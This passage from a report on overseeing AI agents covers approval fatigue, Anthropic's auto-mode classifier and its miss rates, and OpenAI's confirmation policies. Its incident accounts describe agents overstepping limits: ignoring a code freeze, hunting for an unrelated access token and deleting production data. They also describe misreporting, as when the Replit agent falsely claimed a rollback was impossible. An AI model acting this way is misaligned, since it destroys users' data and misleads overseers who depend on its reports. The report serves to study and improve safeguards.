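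These error rates greatly reduce the value of asking. With the earlier values, a wrong action loses 9 and a review subtracts 0.2, so running an action that has a 90% chance of being safe without review has an expected utility of 0. Review by someone who never errs raises it to 0.70, but review at the measured error rates raises it to only 0.13 with the short description and 0.35 with the summary. Real reviewers may do worse, because half of the actions in the study were unsafe and people may pay less attention when almost every request is harmless.

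Software can sometimes enforce an explicit rule without a reviewer. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues used software that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that would break the user's rules or that the software could not check. For one agent, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks.

### Frequent prompts and approval habits

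Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people are more careful when they get fewer prompts. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested.

One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight of the requested actions and left the group to decide on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group saw far fewer prompts but blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, saw about 11 prompts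 each and blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions.

The third group approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% for the group that saw every action. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. But the two groups are not strictly comparable, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan assigned some later participants directly to the third group.

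Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake. In the group that saw every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have wanted that call. But 35% let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 35% let it read private messages.

The simulated day took people only a few minutes, so it could not show how their attention changes over months of use. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. The study therefore warns against treating repeated approval as evidence of trust. It suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action, so that a permanent deletion doesn't look like a routine edit.

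## Records from deployed agents: approvals and incident reports

Experiments on human reviewers last minutes or hours, while people supervise deployed agents for months. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of their records of this longer use. Users and software vendors have also described individual failures where an agent destroyed data. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures cover far more actions than most experiments, but each company chose what to measure and what to release.

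### How often agents stop and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from tool calls by customers' agents that use Claude through its API. In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns have become longer, and by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

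As users gain experience with Claude Code, they let it run without any manual approval more often, in roughly 20% of sessions for users with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to switch from approving each step to watching for trouble. That works for edits they can reverse, but an agent can delete a database before anyone has read the command.

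Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it did so more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but adds that the model may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Complex tasks also involve more choices to ask about, so the agent could ask more often on them even if it were no better at predicting its failures. The study did not measure whether the agent would have failed without the answers.

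Most stops had little to do with preventing harm. A Claude model sorted the reasons for 500,000 of them. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while 13% were to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval before an action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made by the customers' agents. It classified 0.8% as irreversible, so a guard that checked only irreversible calls would check about one in 125. It also found some sign of human involvement in 73% of calls, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because the classifier sometimes reported involvement where there was none. That figure fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Many of the riskiest calls were probably tests rather than real work. Anthropic also could not link separate calls into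 runs, so it would have missed harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps.

### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of actions if 97% were safe and useful.

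Anthropic therefore tested directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

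These reviewers did much worse than the volunteers who judged an even mix of safe and unsafe actions, which fits the worry that people pay less attention when danger is rare. But the reviewers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer at work. Anthropic also published the result as an argument for making the classifier the default.

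Many users had already stopped seeing most permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written rules broad enough to let almost any command run. Without an automatic check, these users would realistically have had no check.

### An automatic check in place of approval

Auto mode is Anthropic's replacement for most permission prompts. As Anthropic first described it, a proposed action goes through these steps:

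1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and edits to files inside the project folder.
2. For other actions, a language model gives a quick yes or no on whether to block. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is yes, the model reasons about the action and decides again.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

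The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could mislead the classifier, and the tools' results, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

| Test set | Error measured | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
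| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage misses more dangerous actions but makes the alarms far more reliable. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the first filter's alarms would be correct, compared with about 17% after both stages. The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

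In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A better forecast of the damage would not have prevented these misses, because the error was about permission. Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement on running without checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

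An outside test had much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios based on four tasks, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. The scenarios varied in how specific the prompt was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 risky actions (81%). The figures imply that fixed rules let 51 of these through before they reached the classifier. The classifier missed 70% of the risky actions that did reach it. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors. Still, the result suggests that a guard's miss rate can depend as much on which actions it examines as on how well it judges them.

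The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding runs and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by showing the classifier more of the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a project contains unsaved work. Its changes lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. Facts about the environment can matter more than a command's wording because the same command can be routine in one project and destructive in another.

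Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers because the users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work, and because the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

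### Confirmation before payments and messages

OpenAI bases confirmation requests on the type of action. The *Operator System Card* described confirmation prompts before critical actions for an earlier agent that used a web browser. Later models have a written policy for when to pause for approval, for example before a purchase. The agent has to recognise that it is about to make a purchase, but it doesn't have to predict whether the purchase will go wrong.

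In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.98 out of 1 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other confirmations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tested whether the policy prevents unwanted outcomes in simulated workplaces. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files or accounts, but each could be completed safely. The table gives the rate of each outcome without the policy, then with it.

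| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8%, 8.0% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0%, 7.4% | 6.8%, 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1%, 8.8% | 4.3%, 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9%, 8.4% | 1.7%, 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

The policy greatly reduced unauthorised transactions by Sol, but helped less with data leaks. An agent can easily detect that it is about to make a payment, but it may not detect that a file it is sharing is confidential. Neither card reports the number of tasks, so the small changes for Astra could be due to chance. Sol's results also depended heavily on the choice of test. With a confirmation policy in both sets of tasks, it scored 0.98 for confirming transactions in one, yet made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4% in the other.

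A confirmation rule is harder to apply to accidental overwriting, because the agent may not detect that its action will destroy something. OpenAI tested whether models left a user's own changes intact when those changes were in the agent's way. Sol scored 0.83, and the previous model scored 0.88. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, both models scored 0.44.

Asking also helps only if the agent waits for an answer. OpenAI states in its product description that Astra waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks, and the Astra system card reports the results. Astra often asked for permission before certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In its reasoning, Astra often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, so it may behave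 differently in real use.

OpenAI has also published a rare estimate of how often serious misbehavior occurs across ordinary tasks. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn, and used another model to simulate the tools' replies. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (about one in 1,600) and 73 of Sol's (about one in 740) as serious misbehavior. The flagged behavior included using a service's secret credentials without permission and weakening a safeguard on software releases. The rates come from a simulation, and both the monitor and the simulated replies can be wrong.

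### The Replit deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The project was under a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin said the agent deleted a database despite instructions not to change any code without permission.

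According to SaaStr's own account, the agent had direct access to the production database and ran destructive commands after some queries returned no results. It also kept changing code despite repeated instructions not to, including eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr had assumed that the preview and development versions of the app used different databases, but they shared one. The agent could have checked which database it was connected to and why the queries were empty before changing anything.

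The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it was impossible to restore the data. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all, and Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data.

The Stack reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The account of what led up to it comes mainly from SaaStr. Masad announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app uses the production database while the editor keeps using the development one.

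### The PocketOS deletion and an unrestricted access token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the company lost its data in April 2026. According to this account, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

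To do this, the agent searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data. The agent used it to send one deletion command, which Railway's software ran without asking for confirmation. The command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database.

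The agent could have checked which environments used the volume, or read Railway's documentation on deletion. It could also have reported the credential problem and stopped.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account. It agrees with Crane's on the command and the excessive access, but the two differ on other points:

| | PocketOS, a day after the deletion | Railway, after the recovery |
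|---|---|---|
| Backups | The deletion removed them, and the latest usable copy was three months old | They looked unavailable to the customer, but Railway also keeps separate disaster backups |
| Access tokens | Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process did not make the choice clear |
| Recovery | Railway could not say whether it was possible | Railway recovered all the data |

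The accounts differ on backups mostly because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data. The disagreement about tokens remains. Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since extended the delay to that route, as Tom's Hardware also reports.

Some early coverage added errors. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, Mallett (2026) wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anthropic supplied the model, but another company makes Cursor. Mallett also describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane's 30 hours were the time without a definite answer about recovery. By then, PocketOS was running again from the old backup, with large gaps. Mallett reports that the missing data came back two days after the deletion.

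### A production database used as a temporary copy

The evidence for a case from July 2026 is weaker because it comes from one developer's Reddit post. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells it in Russian. The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website and reportedly gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the production database, with permission to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure.

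The agent allegedly ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, the software can use a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow's, so the software emptied the production database. This affected all 22 tables, and two were missing after the rebuild because the old files used for it did not include them. The lost data included user accounts and reviews.

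This command looks like a harmless comparison, so a guard that reacts only to words such as "delete" would let it through. The agent could have checked the shadow address against the production address without judging the user's intentions. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

### Vague instructions in Anthropic's incident log

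Anthropic describes several similar problems its own staff have had, drawn from an internal log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

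The agent evidently had permission to issue both commands. In the first case, it needed to ask the user which branches they meant, because it could not have found this out by inspecting the server. In the second, it could have looked up who owned the job. The company adapted these examples to explain what auto mode should block, and does not report what anyone lost or recovered.

Anthropic has also reported near misses from its internal use of Claude Code. In one long session, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small units in which a computing cluster runs software) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed hundreds of GPUs' worth of unfinished training work. Anthropic says auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Public incident reports rarely include such cases, because users have little reason to post about a deletion that never happened.

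### Incidents without a denominator

These cases don't show how often agents destroy data, because calculating a rate requires the number of comparable actions as well as the number of failures. Three deleted databases would be alarming among 1,000 agents with production access, but much less so among ten million. Anthropic's study counts about 8,000 apparently irreversible calls without saying how many went wrong, and the incident reports don't include the number of similar calls that went well. The two sources can't be combined because they cover different products and periods.

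Publicity also distorts the sample. A lost production database is more newsworthy than a wrong entry in a customer's record, which may go unnoticed.

Incident reports can't show whether a probe would have predicted the failure either, because they don't include the model's hidden states. A provider could in principle recompute those states, but only by running the same version of the model on the exact text that preceded the command, including every tool result and hidden instruction. Even then, a warning signal before one disaster would mean little unless the signal was usually absent before harmless commands.

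### What an agent's apology can show

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. Crane presents this as the agent admitting on the record that it ignored its safety rules. Claude Opus 5 reportedly also said it was to blame for emptying the production database.

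The model writes such a reply after reading the record of the run, the news of the disaster and the user's question. Any capable model could work out from that record that the agent had run a destructive command without checking. The apology may therefore describe the agent's actions correctly, but it doesn't show what the model represented before it wrote the command. The apology could read the same whether the model had represented the risk and gone ahead or hadn't represented it at all.

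The Replit case is a reason to doubt even the practical statements an agent makes after a failure. The agent said that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost. A user can check the system to see whether a statement about backups is true, but can't check a statement about what the agent was "thinking" in the same way. Such statements are also doubtful because, in the steering experiments described earlier, models often invented facts to justify decisions that researchers had changed.

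A more useful record would include the agent's estimate, made before the action, of the chance of harm. If software stored this estimate before every deletion, for example, a developer could later compare the estimates for deletions that went well with those for deletions that didn't.

### Which remedy could have worked

The four cases had different causes, so the same remedy would not have worked equally well in all of them. The table gives a judgement for each case, because nobody has rerun them with the remedies in place.

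| Case | Better prediction | Check of the environment | Narrower permissions | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Possible, because the user had forbidden changes | Could have shown that the database was live | No access to production would have prevented it | Restored the data |
| PocketOS | Possible, because nobody had asked for a deletion | Could have shown what the volume held | A token limited to domains would have blocked the command | Restored the data after about two days |
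| Shadow database | Less likely, because the command looked harmless | Comparing two addresses would have revealed the mistake | Read-only access would have prevented it | Restored most of the information |
| Remote branches | Possible, if the agent had noticed the ambiguity | Could not have shown what the user meant | No right to delete shared branches would have prevented it | Not reported |

In the Replit and PocketOS cases, a guard could have had reason to stop the agent without knowing which database was at risk. The Replit agent had been told not to make changes, and the PocketOS agent searched for a credential and deleted a volume when nobody had asked it to do either. Auto mode's rules cover both kinds of behavior, although its classifier can miss them. The guard would be predicting whether the user would object to the action, which is easier to do from the record than predicting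 how much data would be lost.

Asking a person first might not have prevented these incidents, because the people lacked some of the same facts as the agents. SaaStr did not know that its app used a single database, and Crane did not know that the token could delete production data. If the PocketOS agent had asked to delete a staging volume, Crane might have agreed. Checking the live system could have given both the person and the agent the missing fact.

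Narrower permissions don't depend on anyone recognising the danger, but they have to cover every credential the agent can reach. The PocketOS agent lacked suitable access for its task, so it looked for more and found it. This may remain a problem with newer models. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for credential searches, although Astra received fewer flags overall.

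Backups and delayed deletion work after every other check has failed, and they reduce how certain an agent needs to be before acting. If a 48-hour undo period reduces the loss from a mistaken deletion from 999 times the benefit of a correct one to nine times, the execution threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.9. But someone has to notice the mistake in time, and restoring the data doesn't reverse all the harm. The morning after the PocketOS deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were.
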